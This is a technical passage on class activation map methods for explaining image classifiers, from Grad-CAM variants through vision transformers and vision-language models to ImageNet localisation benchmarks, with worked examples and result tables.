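Each activation appears in this sum once, with the factor $w_k^c/Z$. Its gradient is therefore the same at every position, and so is the average over positions:

$$g_k^c(x,y) = \frac{w_k^c}{Z}, \qquad \alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\cdot Z\cdot\frac{w_k^c}{Z} = \frac{w_k^c}{Z}$$

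The Grad-CAM map is then $\mathrm{ReLU}(M_c)/Z$. The factor $1/Z$ disappears when software rescales the heatmap, which leaves the class activation map with its negative values set to zero. In the two-class example from the previous section, class A has weights 1 and −0.5 on a 2 by 2 grid, so the gradients are 0.25 and −0.125 in every cell. The Grad-CAM map is 1 in the top left corner and 0 elsewhere, which is a quarter of the clipped map for A.

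A Grad-CAM heatmap from the last convolutional layer of a ResNet or DenseNet is a class activation map computed in a different way. It has the same ambiguity between classes and, before clipping, the same exact link to the class score. This equality holds only at the last convolutional layer, because the part of the network after any earlier layer is non-linear. Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps located objects progressively worse at earlier layers.

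### Class score or probability

Selvaraju and colleagues differentiate the class score, but some software differentiates the softmax probability, so the two versions explain different quantities. Lerma and Lucas (2022) came across such implementations and point out in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* that a third-party model may not give easy access to its scores.

The derivative of softmax, which Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, also use, is

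$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial f_k(x,y)} = P_c\Bigl(g_k^c(x,y) - \sum_j P_j\, g_k^j(x,y)\Bigr)$$

In a GAP network, this turns the channel weights into

$$\frac{P_c}{Z}\Bigl(w_k^c - \sum_j P_j\, w_k^j\Bigr)$$

The weight of the class is now measured against the average weight of all classes, with each class counted according to its probability. Any amount added to every class's weight cancels, so the ambiguity disappears. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, proved a more general version for any network and any layer. If $E_c$ is the Grad-CAM map for the score of class $c$ before the ReLU, the map for its probability is

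$$E_c^{\text{prob}} = P_c \sum_{j\neq c} P_j\,(E_c - E_j)$$

This is a sum of contrast maps that gives the most weight to the most probable rival classes. Finer-CAM requires the user to choose how many similar classes to compare, whereas here the network's probabilities determine the rivals.

With only two classes, the probability-based map is a multiple of their contrast map. In the running example, the score-based map for B has the value 2 in the top left cell and in both bottom cells, before Grad-CAM's factor of 1/4. The probability-based map is proportional to −2 and 0 in the top row and 3 and 3 in the bottom row. The ReLU then removes the top left cell from B's heatmap, which is right for the question "why B and not A?", because that cell favours A.

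Cai gives a similar case with a real photograph, where Grad-CAM on the score for "tiger cat" also highlighted a boxer dog, and Grad-CAM on the probability did not. But when the network is nearly certain, $P_j$ is close to zero for every rival class, and the whole probability-based map shrinks towards zero. A ResNet-18 gave an image of an axolotl a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$, and the probability-based map failed to highlight the animal. Rescaling would undo a uniform shrinkage in exact arithmetic, so the failure comes from limited numerical precision.

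*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) favours probabilities for gradient methods in general but makes an exception for Grad-CAM because of this problem. Cai proposes explaining the sum of the score and the logarithm of the probability. This keeps the map visible when the network is certain, but part of the ambiguity returns because the result includes the ordinary score map. No choice is best for every purpose, and a heatmap is hard to interpret unless its maker reports which quantity it explains.

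### Where the averaging goes wrong

Averaging the gradient over positions loses no information in a GAP network, because each channel's gradient is the same at every position. In a network with a fully connected layer, each position has its own weight. Suppose the last convolutional layer has one channel with two cells. The left cell has an activation of 1 and a weight of 4 for the class, and the right cell has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0. The class score is 4 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 4, all from the left cell.

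The gradients are 4 and 0, so Grad-CAM's weight is their average, 2. Its map is 2 on the left and 6 on the right, so the brightest cell is the one the network does not use.

Draelos and Carin explain that this happens because Grad-CAM multiplies each whole feature map by one number. The result keeps the map's pattern, with its sign flipped if the number is negative, and loses any information in the gradients about which positions matter. *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) reached the same conclusion from an axiom of fair credit, under which an input that never affects the output should receive no credit. Grad-CAM can violate this axiom whenever gradients vary across the map. The paper's fix moves in small steps from blank features to the real ones and adds up the gradients for each position separately.

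Draelos and Carin propose a simpler repair called HiResCAM, which multiplies gradient and activation cell by cell and only then adds up the channels:

$$H_c(x,y) = \sum_k g_k^c(x,y)\, f_k(x,y)$$

In the example, this gives 4 × 1 = 4 on the left and 0 × 3 = 0 on the right, which is each side's actual contribution to the score.

The proof for any network that ends in one fully connected layer follows the derivation of the class activation map, with a separate weight for each position. The score is

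$$S_c = \sum_{x,y}\sum_k w_k^c(x,y)\, f_k(x,y) + b_c$$

The gradient of the score with respect to an activation is that activation's weight, $g_k^c(x,y) = w_k^c(x,y)$. Putting this into the definition of $H_c$ gives exactly the inner sum, so

$$\sum_{x,y} H_c(x,y) = S_c - b_c$$

Each cell's value is therefore its contribution to the score, apart from the bias. If all the weights for a channel are equal to $w_k^c/Z$, the network is a GAP network and HiResCAM reduces to the class activation map divided by $Z$.

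The guarantee covers few networks in common use. HiResCAM and Grad-CAM give the same map on standard ResNets and DenseNets, so Draelos and Carin had to remove the GAP layer from versions of both networks to compare the methods. Neither method has a guarantee on VGG-16, which has three fully connected layers. For example, the hidden unit from the first section outputs 1, but gradient times activation gives 2 to the cell on the dog's head and 2 to the cell on its tail. The difference is the bias of −3, which belongs to neither cell.

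HiResCAM's formula, applied to the image instead of the last feature maps, is gradient times input. In the networks covered by the proof, only a linear layer separates the last feature maps from the score, so the gradients are fixed weights and the products add up to the score, apart from any bias term. Dozens of non-linear layers separate the pixels from the score, so the gradients at the pixels are noisy and change with the image. Draelos and Carin add that HiResCAM is easy to include in training because the gradients it needs are weights the forward pass already uses.

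Cai arrives at the same formula through the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. It gives each player the average amount that player adds, taken over all the orders in which the players could join. Cai treats the cells of the grid as players and the class score as the payoff. If a linear approximation replaces the network above the feature maps, the Shapley value of a cell is its HiResCAM value. The approximation is exact when that part of the network is a single linear layer.

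ShapleyCAM, Cai's own method, adds a second-order term for the curvature of the network and needs one more backward pass. On a GAP network, the class score is linear in the last feature maps, so its second-order term is zero. The term still has an effect only because Cai also includes the logarithm of the probability in the payoff.

### Other ways to weight the feature maps

Chattopadhyay and colleagues designed Grad-CAM++ for pictures with several objects of the same class. In their made-up example, three feature maps with 80 cells each detect objects covering 15, 4 and 2 cells, and the gradient is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM's weights are then 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smaller objects almost disappear from the map. Grad-CAM++ drops negative gradients and gives every cell its own coefficient before adding up the rest:

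$$w_k = \sum_{x,y} a_k(x,y)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(g_k^c(x,y)\bigr), \qquad a_k(x,y) = \frac{1}{2 + g_k^c(x,y)\sum_{x',y'} f_k(x',y')}$$

Here $a_k$ is zero where the gradient is zero. Lerma and Lucas simplified the published formula, which has squares and cubes of the gradient, to this one. The simplified formula needs no more passes than Grad-CAM. But the example could not arise in a GAP network, because there the gradient is the same on and off the object.

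Lerma and Lucas found several errors in the derivation of the Grad-CAM++ coefficients. The derivation uses only one equation per class to determine thousands of unknowns, and it treats the coefficients as constants although they depend on the activations. They compare the second error to solving $ax = x^2$ for $a$ by differentiating both sides and concluding that $a = 2x$, when the answer is $a = x$.

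They also measured the coefficients in VGG-16 on 10,000 images. Almost all were close to 1/2, which makes Grad-CAM++ practically the same as Grad-CAM with negative gradients left out. In a few cells the denominator came close to zero, and the coefficients ranged from about −1.4 million to 560,000. Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that their own method did much worse when they kept the negative gradients. This suggests that any advantage of Grad-CAM++ comes from dropping negative gradients, and that the elaborate coefficients add little.

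LayerCAM also drops negative gradients but gives each cell its own weight, $\mathrm{ReLU}(g_k^c(x,y))$. This makes it usable at earlier layers, where the maps are finer, and users often merge maps from several depths.

Leaving out negative gradients can make evidence against a class look like evidence for it. Suppose two channels have the values 1 and 4 in the same cell, with weights 1 and −0.5. The cell contributes 1 − 2 = −1 to the mean that gives the score, but LayerCAM drops the negative term and shows the cell as positive evidence. Cai tests this on the photograph of the cat and the boxer by choosing "yellow lady's slipper", an orchid, as the class. A good map should not highlight the animals, and Cai lists Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM among the methods that often locate an object instead of explaining the prediction. Which weights are negative also depends on the arbitrary amount that the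 weights of all the classes may share.

XGrad-CAM keeps one weight per channel but averages the gradients in proportion to the activations:

$$w_k = \frac{\sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y)\,g_k^c(x,y)}{\sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y)}$$

Each channel then has the same total as in HiResCAM. In the two-cell example, the weight is 4/4 = 1 and the map's values are 1 and 3. These add up to the correct score of 4, but most of it is still in the wrong cell.

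The remaining methods avoid gradients. *Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) measures each channel by its effect on the score. It enlarges each feature map to the size of the image, rescales it to run from 0 to 1, and multiplies the image by it, so that only the regions where the channel is active stay visible. The network then scores each masked image, and a softmax over the channels turns these scores into weights.

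Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, give the formula with a baseline image's score subtracted from each masked score. The subtraction has no effect, because softmax gives the same weights when every score shifts by the same amount. The softmax also makes every weight positive, so no channel can count against the class. It exaggerates differences too, since a channel whose masked image scores 5 points higher than another's gets about 148 times the weight.

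Ablation-CAM sets one channel at a time to zero and uses the relative fall in the score, $(S_c - S_c^{-k})/S_c$, as that channel's weight. In a GAP network without biases, removing channel $k$ lowers the score by $w_k^c F_k$, where $F_k$ is the channel's average, so the weight is $w_k^c F_k/S_c$. Ablation-CAM therefore does not reproduce the class activation map even where that map divides the score exactly among locations, because a channel's strength enters twice, once in the weight and again in the feature map. Dividing by a negative score also reverses the sign of every weight.

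Eigen-CAM does not use the class. It arranges the activations in a table with one row per cell and one column per channel, and finds the combination of channels that captures the most activity (the first principal component). The map shows the strength of that combination in each cell. In the running example, the method selects the first feature map, which is active only in the top left corner, although the network predicts B and the bottom row favours B over A.

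The table compares the methods. $K$ is the number of channels, $I$ is the image, and $H_k$ is channel $k$'s enlarged and rescaled feature map. The third column gives each method's map for the two-cell example, where the correct division is 4 and 0.

| Method | Weight of channel $k$ | Two-cell example | Result on a GAP network | Passes per map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | mean of $g_k^c$ | 2, 6 | class activation map, negatives removed | 1 forward, 1 partial backward |
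| HiResCAM | $g_k^c(x,y)$ in each cell | 4, 0 | class activation map | 1 forward, 1 partial backward |
| XGrad-CAM | mean of $g_k^c$, weighted by activation | 1, 3 | class activation map, negatives removed | 1 forward, 1 partial backward |
| Grad-CAM++ | sum of $a_k\,\mathrm{ReLU}(g_k^c)$ | 0.22, 0.67 | channels with positive weights only, strong ones reduced | 1 forward, 1 partial backward |
| LayerCAM | $\mathrm{ReLU}(g_k^c(x,y))$ in each cell | 4, 0 | channels with positive weights only | 1 forward, 1 partial backward |
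| Score-CAM | softmax of $S_c(I \odot H_k)$ over channels | 1, 3 | differs from the class activation map | $K + 1$ forward |
| Ablation-CAM | $(S_c - S_c^{-k})/S_c$ | 1, 3 | weights $w_k^c F_k / S_c$ | $K + 1$ forward |
| Eigen-CAM | share of $k$ in the first principal component | 1, 3 | same map for every class | 1 forward |

With a single channel, every method that gives the channel one weight must produce a map in the proportion 1 to 3. Only the two methods with a weight for each cell find the left cell. With more channels, the errors may partly cancel, which can hide the problem but doesn't remove it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues confirmed this on a trained network that could not use the bottom of the image, where only HiResCAM left that part dark.

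The methods also differ greatly in how much computation they need. A Score-CAM map takes 513 forward passes for VGG-16's 512 channels and 2,049 for a ResNet-50. Cai estimates that running a ResNet-50 on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would take more than 32 hours with Score-CAM and 30 minutes with Grad-CAM. That is about 2.3 seconds per image instead of 0.04, which is acceptable for a few images but not for a large collection. Ablation-CAM can take less computation than its number of passes suggests, because only the layers after the removed channel need to run again.

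### How the family has grown

The 57 papers that Eshghi and colleagues reviewed in 2026 fall into eight groups. The largest include gradient-free methods, methods for convolutional networks that use gradients or related signals, and high-resolution methods. Much of the later work fixes a weakness in an earlier method. *Cluster-CAM* (2023), for example, groups similar feature maps so that a gradient-free method needs fewer forward passes. Eshghi and colleagues also describe ReciproCAM, which masks positions in the feature maps instead of whole channels and reportedly runs 148 times faster than Score-CAM.

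Integrated Grad-CAM adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the image, so it can still credit units that have stopped responding to small changes. Relevance-CAM replaces gradients with a rule that passes shares of the score backwards layer by layer, which gives steadier maps at early layers. Augmented Grad-CAM combines the maps of several transformed copies of an image into a single sharper map. Feature Activation Mapping explains a network's internal description of an image instead of a class score, which suits tasks such as recognising the same person in two photographs.

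Another group of methods uses the maps to train networks, often to outline objects without hand-drawn masks. This training works better when a map covers the whole object instead of only the part the network used, so a method can become more useful for training while showing less accurately what the network used.

The review compares results only where papers used the same test, and on one such test with VGG-16 it found that newer methods did not always beat older ones. Its count of 57 papers understates the size of the family. The review left out papers that only apply Grad-CAM, and it searched a fixed set of publishers, so it missed XGrad-CAM and HiResCAM.

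## Class activation maps in vision transformers and image-text models

Vision transformers represent an image as a list of vectors instead of a stack of feature maps. The class activation map formula still works if the classifier averages these vectors, although each value is less specific to its place in the image. Many transformers don't average them, so researchers have had to find other ways to link places in the image to the output.

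### Patch tokens, attention and the class token

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, so a 224-pixel image gives a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. A linear layer turns each patch into a vector, the patch token, and the network adds a learned vector that encodes the patch's position. The network also includes a class token, which belongs to no patch. The tokens then pass through a series of blocks. For each token, self-attention computes positive weights over all the tokens that add up to 1, then adds the weighted sum of the tokens' contents to that token. Several attention heads do this in parallel with different weights. A small multilayer network (MLP) then processes each token separately. After the last block, a linear layer computes the class scores from either the average of the patch tokens or the class token alone.

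### When the classifier averages the patch tokens

Let $t_{n,d}$ be entry $d$ of patch token $n$ after the last block. With $N$ patches, the same reordering as in a GAP network gives

$$S_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n M_c(n) + b_c, \qquad M_c(n) = \sum_d w_d^c\, t_{n,d}$$

The entries of a token act as channels, and the values $M_c(n)$, laid out on the 14 by 14 grid, form the class activation map. The score therefore splits exactly into one contribution per token.

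By the time the map is computed, attention has moved information between tokens. Suppose an image has two patches, each token has a single entry, and the class weight is 1. The left token holds 4, the right token holds 0, and each attends equally to both. Attention adds 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2 to each token, which makes them 6 and 2. The class score is their average, 4, and the map gives the right patch a quarter of the total, although all the evidence came from the left.

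Unlike a cell in a ResNet-50, which favours the centre of its receptive field, a token has no built-in preference for nearby pixels and can draw on the opposite corner of the image even in the first block. According to *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025), this is why the content of single tokens becomes more complex in deeper layers.

### When it reads only the class token

If the linear layer takes only the class token as input, the patch tokens output by the last block do not affect the score. Their gradients are therefore zero, as Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) point out in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, so Grad-CAM on these tokens gives a blank map.

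Going one block back does not produce an exact split either. Leaving out normalisation steps, the final class token is

$$t_* = t_*^{\text{prev}} + \sum_n A_{*n}\, v_n + \text{MLP output}$$

where $A_{*n}$ is the class token's attention weight on token $n$ and $v_n$ is that token's transformed content. The middle term has a separate part for each patch. The first term is what the class token had already collected in earlier blocks, and the MLP output is a non-linear function of everything before it. Dividing either among the patches raises the same problem as VGG's hidden units, where the shares of one output had no unique value.

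### Combining attention with token scores

One solution is to change the classifier. *TS-CAM* (Gao, Wan and colleagues, 2021) replaces the classifier of a transformer pretrained on ImageNet with a 3 by 3 convolution over the grid of patch tokens. The convolution produces one map per class, and the average of each map is the class score, as in Network in Network. Each map therefore divides its class score exactly among the grid positions.

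The class maps located objects badly, so Gao and colleagues added a second map by averaging the class token's attention weights on the patches over all heads and blocks. This attention map is the same for every class. Their method, TS-CAM, multiplies it by the class map, cell by cell, and the products no longer add up to the class score.

To compare the class map, the attention map and their product, they drew a box from each for the correct class and counted it as right if its IoU with the true box exceeded 0.5. On the CUB-200 bird photographs, the class map alone was right for 18.3% of images, the attention map for 73.0%, and their product for 87.8%. On ImageNet the figures were 46.0%, 54.7% and 67.6%, compared with 59.0% for class activation maps from VGG-16. The attention map seems to outline whatever stands out, and the class map seems to help select the right object. On one ImageNet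 photograph, the attention map alone covered a building instead of the labelled object.

Gao and colleagues attribute the weak class maps to the patch tokens having become similar to one another. The network they started from may also have contributed. A transformer trained to classify from its class token gives the patch outputs of its last block no training signal, so fine-tuning had to make those outputs useful. A transformer that averages its patch tokens from the start might produce better maps.

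### Tracing relevance back through attention

Other methods leave the network unchanged and follow the attention weights backwards. The simplest, attention rollout, averages each block's attention weights over the heads, adds the identity matrix to account for the token's own content, and multiplies the resulting matrices across all blocks. In the two-patch example, this traces the 2 in the right token back to the left patch. But rollout gives the same map for every class, and it treats attention that lowered the score as if it had raised it.

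Chefer and colleagues correct both faults. Their method starts with a relevance of 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the others, and passes it back layer by layer in proportion to what each input contributed. Skip connections can make the shares explode. If the two inputs are 100 and −99, their sum is 1 and their shares of it are 100 and −99. The method rescales these to about 0.5 each, so the total stays at 1. For each block $b$ it then computes

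$$\bar{A}^{(b)} = I + \text{mean over heads of } \bigl(\nabla A^{(b)} \odot R^{(b)}\bigr)^+$$

where $\nabla A^{(b)}$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to the attention weights, $R^{(b)}$ is their relevance, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $+$ sets negative values to zero. Multiplying these matrices over all the blocks and reading the class token's row gives one value per patch.

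*Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) simplified the rule by using the attention weights in place of $R^{(b)}$. Suppose one head gives patch 1 a weight of 0.8 with a gradient of 1, and another gives patch 2 a weight of 0.9 with a gradient of −1. Plain averaging gives patch 2 the higher value, 0.45 against 0.4. The new rule gives 0.4 to patch 1 and zero to patch 2, because the negative gradient means that more attention to patch 2 would lower the model's score. The 2021 version also covers models in which text tokens attend to image tokens, by keeping a separate relevance matrix for each pairing of the two token types.

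On 4,276 ImageNet images with hand-drawn outlines, the 2020 method reached a mean IoU of 62.0%, against 55.4% for rollout and 40.8% for a version of Grad-CAM that uses the last block's attention as its feature map. Using only the last block gave 59.9%, so tracing relevance through the whole network added about two points. Unlike a class activation map, the method's map does not split the class score among image locations, because the method discards negative contributions and rescales the rest.

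### A text in place of a class

OpenAI's CLIP has no fixed list of classes. One encoder turns the image into a vector $v$, another turns a text into a vector $u$, and the score is their cosine similarity. If $v$ were the average of patch vectors $v_n$, the score would split as before:

$$\frac{v\cdot u}{\|v\|\,\|u\|} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \frac{v_n\cdot u}{\|v\|\,\|u\|}$$

If an image-text model's image encoder ended in global average pooling (GAP) and a linear layer, the text vector would replace the class weights, so any phrase could have a map. CLIP's transformer encoders use the class token instead of GAP, and its ResNet encoders do not end in GAP and a linear layer either.

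*gScoreCAM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) adapts Score-CAM to CLIP. It computes the gradient of the image-text similarity for each of the 3,072 channels in CLIP's last convolutional layer and keeps the 300 channels with the highest average gradient. It then masks the image with each of these channels and uses the resulting similarities as weights, whereas Score-CAM does this for every channel. A map took 7.4 seconds, compared with 55.8 for Score-CAM.

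On COCO photographs, 20.8% of gScoreCAM's boxes were correct, compared with 20.4% for Score-CAM and 11.6% for Grad-CAM. Choosing gScoreCAM's 300 channels at random instead of by gradient gave 18.6%, so most of its advantage over Grad-CAM comes from Score-CAM's weights and only about two points come from the gradients. On a CLIP transformer, Chen and colleagues had to use the second-to-last block because the last block's patch gradients are zero. gScoreCAM scored 12.7% there, about the same as the 2021 method by Chefer and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues list poor generalisation to transformers as a limitation.

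They also applied gScoreCAM to a well-known failure in which CLIP labels an apple "iPod" with 99.7% confidence after someone sticks a paper note with that word on it. The map for "Granny Smith" covered the apple, and the map for "iPod" covered the note. They concluded that CLIP could tell the objects apart and failed only because the picture contained more than one. However, the same maps would appear if CLIP treated the written word as an iPod.

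### Reading the output layer at each patch

Many newer image-text models pass the patch tokens into a language model, which writes an answer. For example, CLIP's image encoder in LLaVA 1.5 produces 576 patch tokens, a small adapter network converts them, and the language model reads them before the user's question. The language model's output layer has a vector of weights for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. It scores each candidate for the next word by multiplying the candidate's weights by the vector at the last position and summing the products.

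The logit lens, from a 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous author nostalgebraist, applies this output layer at earlier layers and other positions. At an image position, the calculation is the class activation map formula with a word's weights in place of a class's. Each layer adds its output to a running total, and the logit lens is applied to that total partway through the network. A related technique, direct logit attribution, uses the same sum to split the final score among the network's parts.

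Unlike the values in a class activation map, the values at a language model's image positions do not add up to the output score, because the model computes the next word's score only at the last position. The values at the image positions show which words each patch's vector resembles, and the model may or may not use that information.

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, measured how well the readings match the picture. They took 170 COCO photographs with a fairly large object and checked which word scored highest at each of the object's patches. In the best layer for each image, on average layer 26 of 33, the object's name scored highest at 23.7% of these patches. In a second model, Qwen2-VL-2B, the figure was only 6.5%. The measure is strict because it doesn't count the many patches that decoded to details of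 the object, such as "diam" and "cross" on a patterned sweater. But choosing the best layer separately for each image raises the result.

They also tested whether information about an object stays at its position. They selected images with a small object that the model identified correctly but missed when noise covered it. Then they replaced some of the image tokens with an average token before passing them to the language model, and recorded how often a correct answer became wrong.

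| Tokens replaced (average number) | Object missing from description | Wrong answer to an open question |
|---|---|---|
| The object's own patches (12.6) | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Those and their immediate neighbours (33.4) | 71.8% | 86.7% |
| Patches chosen by integrated gradients (40) | 48.7% | 50.0% |
| Random patches (40) | 2.4% | 0.0% |

Removing an object's own patches often left enough information to name it, so the information had spread, but mostly to neighbouring patches. Attention can move information anywhere in the image, but in this model it seems to have kept most of the information nearby. The result applies to small objects in simple scenes and doesn't show how the model answers questions about relations or the scene as a whole.

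Later papers found several problems with using the readings as heatmaps. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) explains that the readings depend only on the image, because the image comes before the question and each token can attend only to earlier ones. The map for "cat" is therefore the same whatever the user asks. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) found that patches often decode to commas or to words like "a" and "in". Removing a component that reflects the structure of text made the same patches decode to words such as "bench" and "refrigerator". *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that a few tokens have very long vectors, which inflate their scores, and uses cosine similarity to remove the effect of length.

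*Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to draw a heatmap for each word the model writes. In one caption, the map for "fork" also covered a plate, which the caption had already mentioned. This is probably because the two words have similar weights, as the two blue birds did in Finer-CAM. Li and colleagues attribute it to interference from earlier words, but the image tokens come before the caption, so the map for "fork" would have covered the plate even if the model had never written "plate". They subtract a weighted combination of the earlier words' maps, which is useful whichever explanation is right. They tested their maps only against object outlines, because masking parts of the image changes the text the model writes.

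### A map built from the model's own answers

*AnswerMap* (2026) uses only the model's answers. It cuts the image into 8 horizontal and 8 vertical bands, shows the model each band alone, and asks whether the target is present. The band's score is the probability of "yes" relative to "no". Each cell of the 8 by 8 map gets its row's score multiplied by its column's score, so a cell whose row scores 0.9 and column scores 0.8 gets 0.72. A map takes 16 questions, and the method also works on closed models that report answer probabilities.

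The paper tests the map in two ways. In the agreement test, the researchers asked the model to point at a described object and measured how often the map gave that point a higher value than a random cell (chance is 0.5). In the deletion test, they greyed out the 8 cells with the highest values, an eighth of the image, and counted how many correct answers changed. The questions came from TextVQA, which covers writing in photographs, and GQA, which covers objects and their relations. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model. Occlusion on the same grid needs 65 runs of the model.

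| Method | Agreement | Answers changed, TextVQA | Answers changed, GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 0.824 | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Occlusion | 0.649 | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Chefer's 2021 method | 0.656 | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Token Activation Map | 0.693 | 33.2% | 8.8% |
| Attention, best layer | 0.380 | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Random | 0.486 | 8.2% | 4.5% |

Two control experiments computed the map from a different image but kept the same point. Agreement was exactly 0.5 with a blank image and 0.475 with an image from another example, so the map depends on the image. Attention scored below chance because most of it went to a few tokens unrelated to the question.

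AnswerMap's advantage over occlusion in the deletion test was less than one point on each of the three other models, although it needs only a quarter as many runs. The agreement test compares two answers from the same model to nearly the same question, so a high score shows that the model is consistent about where an object is, but not that it used that region to answer a different question. The deletion test comes closer to showing that, but on TextVQA any map that covers the relevant text would do well, whether or not it reflects the model's processing.

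Multiplying rows by columns also creates false peaks. If one matching object is at the top left and another at the bottom right, the map also has high values in the empty top-right and bottom-left corners, because their rows and columns both scored high. The map can also be a worse guide to what the model can locate than the model's own pointing. The map's average position fell inside the correct box for 67.5% of described objects, while the model's pointing was right for 94.5%. The map did better for Lingshu-7B, a medical model that often failed to give usable coordinates, with 57.7% against 46.7% for pointing.

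## Localisation benchmarks

Most published scores for class activation maps come from comparing them with boxes or outlines that people drew around objects. The network learns from image labels alone, software turns its heatmap into a box, and the score is how often that box matches the drawn one. The task is useful in itself, because drawing boxes by hand is slow, and it lets researchers score every method. But the scores depend heavily on how researchers choose the box, and a map can produce a good box without faithfully showing the evidence the network used.

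### The original ImageNet experiment

Zhou and colleagues rebuilt three ImageNet classifiers as GAP networks and removed some of the last layers to keep the feature maps fairly large. The size of the maps before averaging, which they called the mapping resolution, was 14 by 14 for VGG and GoogLeNet and 13 by 13 for AlexNet.

"Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization" keeps the part of the class activation map above 20% of its maximum, finds the largest connected region, and draws the tightest box around it. It does this for each of the network's five most probable classes. The ImageNet challenge counts a picture as correct if one of the five guesses names the right class and its box has an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5 with a true box.

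That criterion is stricter than it sounds. If an object is 96 pixels square, a box that extends 20 pixels beyond it on every side has an IoU of (96/136)², or 0.498, and fails. In a 224-pixel image, 20 pixels is less than the width of one cell in a 7 by 7 grid and slightly more than the width of one cell in a 14 by 14 grid.

Removing layers made the networks worse at classification. GoogLeNet's top-1 error rose from 31.9% to 35.0%, somewhat more than VGG's. A localisation counts as wrong if the class is wrong, so the published localisation errors combine classification and localisation mistakes. The last column of the table separates them by dividing the share of pictures with a correct class and box by the share with a correct class. The Grad-CAM row comes from Selvaraju and colleagues, and all figures in the table are top-5 results on the validation images.

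| Network and map | Grid | Classification error | Localisation error | Box correct when the class is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GoogLeNet, class activation map | 7 by 7 | 11.3% | 49.3% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet with GAP, class activation map | 14 by 14 | 13.2% | 43.0% | 65.7% |
| GoogLeNet with max pooling, class activation map | 14 by 14 | 13.9% | 45.3% | 63.6% |
| VGG with GAP, class activation map | 14 by 14 | 12.2% | 45.1% | 62.5% |
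| Unmodified VGG-16, Grad-CAM | 14 by 14 | 10.9% | 46.4% | 60.1% |

The modified GoogLeNet's finer grid seems to have made the largest difference. The original GoogLeNet was the better classifier, but its boxes were right much less often, which Zhou and colleagues attributed to its 7 by 7 grid. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the grid, though, because the modified network also lost several layers and gained a new one.

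Zhou and colleagues expected average pooling to cover more of an object than max pooling. Suppose a dog occupies four cells with the values 8, 0, 0 and 0, which have a maximum of 8 and an average of 2. If the three zeros rise to 4, the maximum is still 8 but the average becomes 5. Averaging therefore encourages the network to respond to more of the dog, but doesn't guarantee that it will, because values of 20, 0, 0 and 0 also average 5.

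Localisation error was 2.3 points lower with average pooling than with max pooling when five guesses were allowed, and 1.4 points lower with one guess. The 2.3-point gap is about 1,100 of the 50,000 validation images, too many to be explained by which images happened to be in the set. However, Zhou and colleagues reported only one result for each kind of pooling, on a single architecture, so the gap could partly reflect differences between training runs. Averaging probably helps a little, but the experiment doesn't show whether it helps for the reason they gave.

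### The headline figure, birds and new tasks

The abstract of the class activation mapping paper reports a localisation error of 37.1%, compared with 34.2% for an AlexNet trained on boxes. Both figures come from the challenge's test set, where the plain procedure gave 42.9%. Zhou and colleagues reduced this to 37.1% by changing how they used the five permitted guesses. They submitted a tight box and a loose box for each of the two most probable classes and a loose box for the third, instead of one box for each of five classes. They adopted this rule because it improved results on the validation set, so the choice relied on human-drawn boxes.

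AlexNet was also an old baseline by then. A GoogLeNet trained on boxes had an error of 26.7%, and the same architecture trained without boxes had an error 10 points higher with the box-selection rule and 16 points higher without it. The experiment still showed that a network could learn much about where objects are from image labels alone. Boxes drawn from input gradients, the main earlier alternative, had a test error of 46.4%.

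Zhou and colleagues also tested the GAP version of GoogLeNet on the CUB-200 bird photographs, with a new linear classifier for the 200 species. The model's bounding boxes were correct for 41.0% of the images, compared with 5.5% by chance. Cropping the photographs to these boxes and classifying them again raised accuracy from 63.0% to 67.8%. Cropping to hand-drawn boxes raised it to 70.5%, so the automatic boxes gave about two thirds of that gain.

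On eight other collections of scenes, objects and actions, the same procedure classified about as well as the original GoogLeNet, scoring 70.6% against 72.0% on 40 kinds of human action, for example. The maps highlighted plausible details, such as the mop for "cleaning the floor". When a classifier was trained to tell 350 street photographs containing text apart from outdoor scenes, its maps highlighted the text. These selected examples show the method's range, but without box scores they don't measure how accurately it localises.

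### Grad-CAM on the same benchmark

With five guesses, Grad-CAM on an unmodified VGG-16 had a localisation error of 46.4%, slightly worse than the class activation map's 45.1%. With one guess, Grad-CAM had the lower error, 56.5% against 57.2%, and the Grad-CAM paper presents this as an improvement.

The unmodified network that Grad-CAM uses had a top-guess error of 30.4%, compared with 33.4% for the network modified for class activation mapping. Among pictures with the right top guess, Grad-CAM's box was correct for 62.5% and the class activation map's box for 64.3%. Grad-CAM's advantage in getting both the class and the box right therefore came from keeping the better classifier. That helps someone who needs both, but it isn't evidence that Grad-CAM's heatmap is better.

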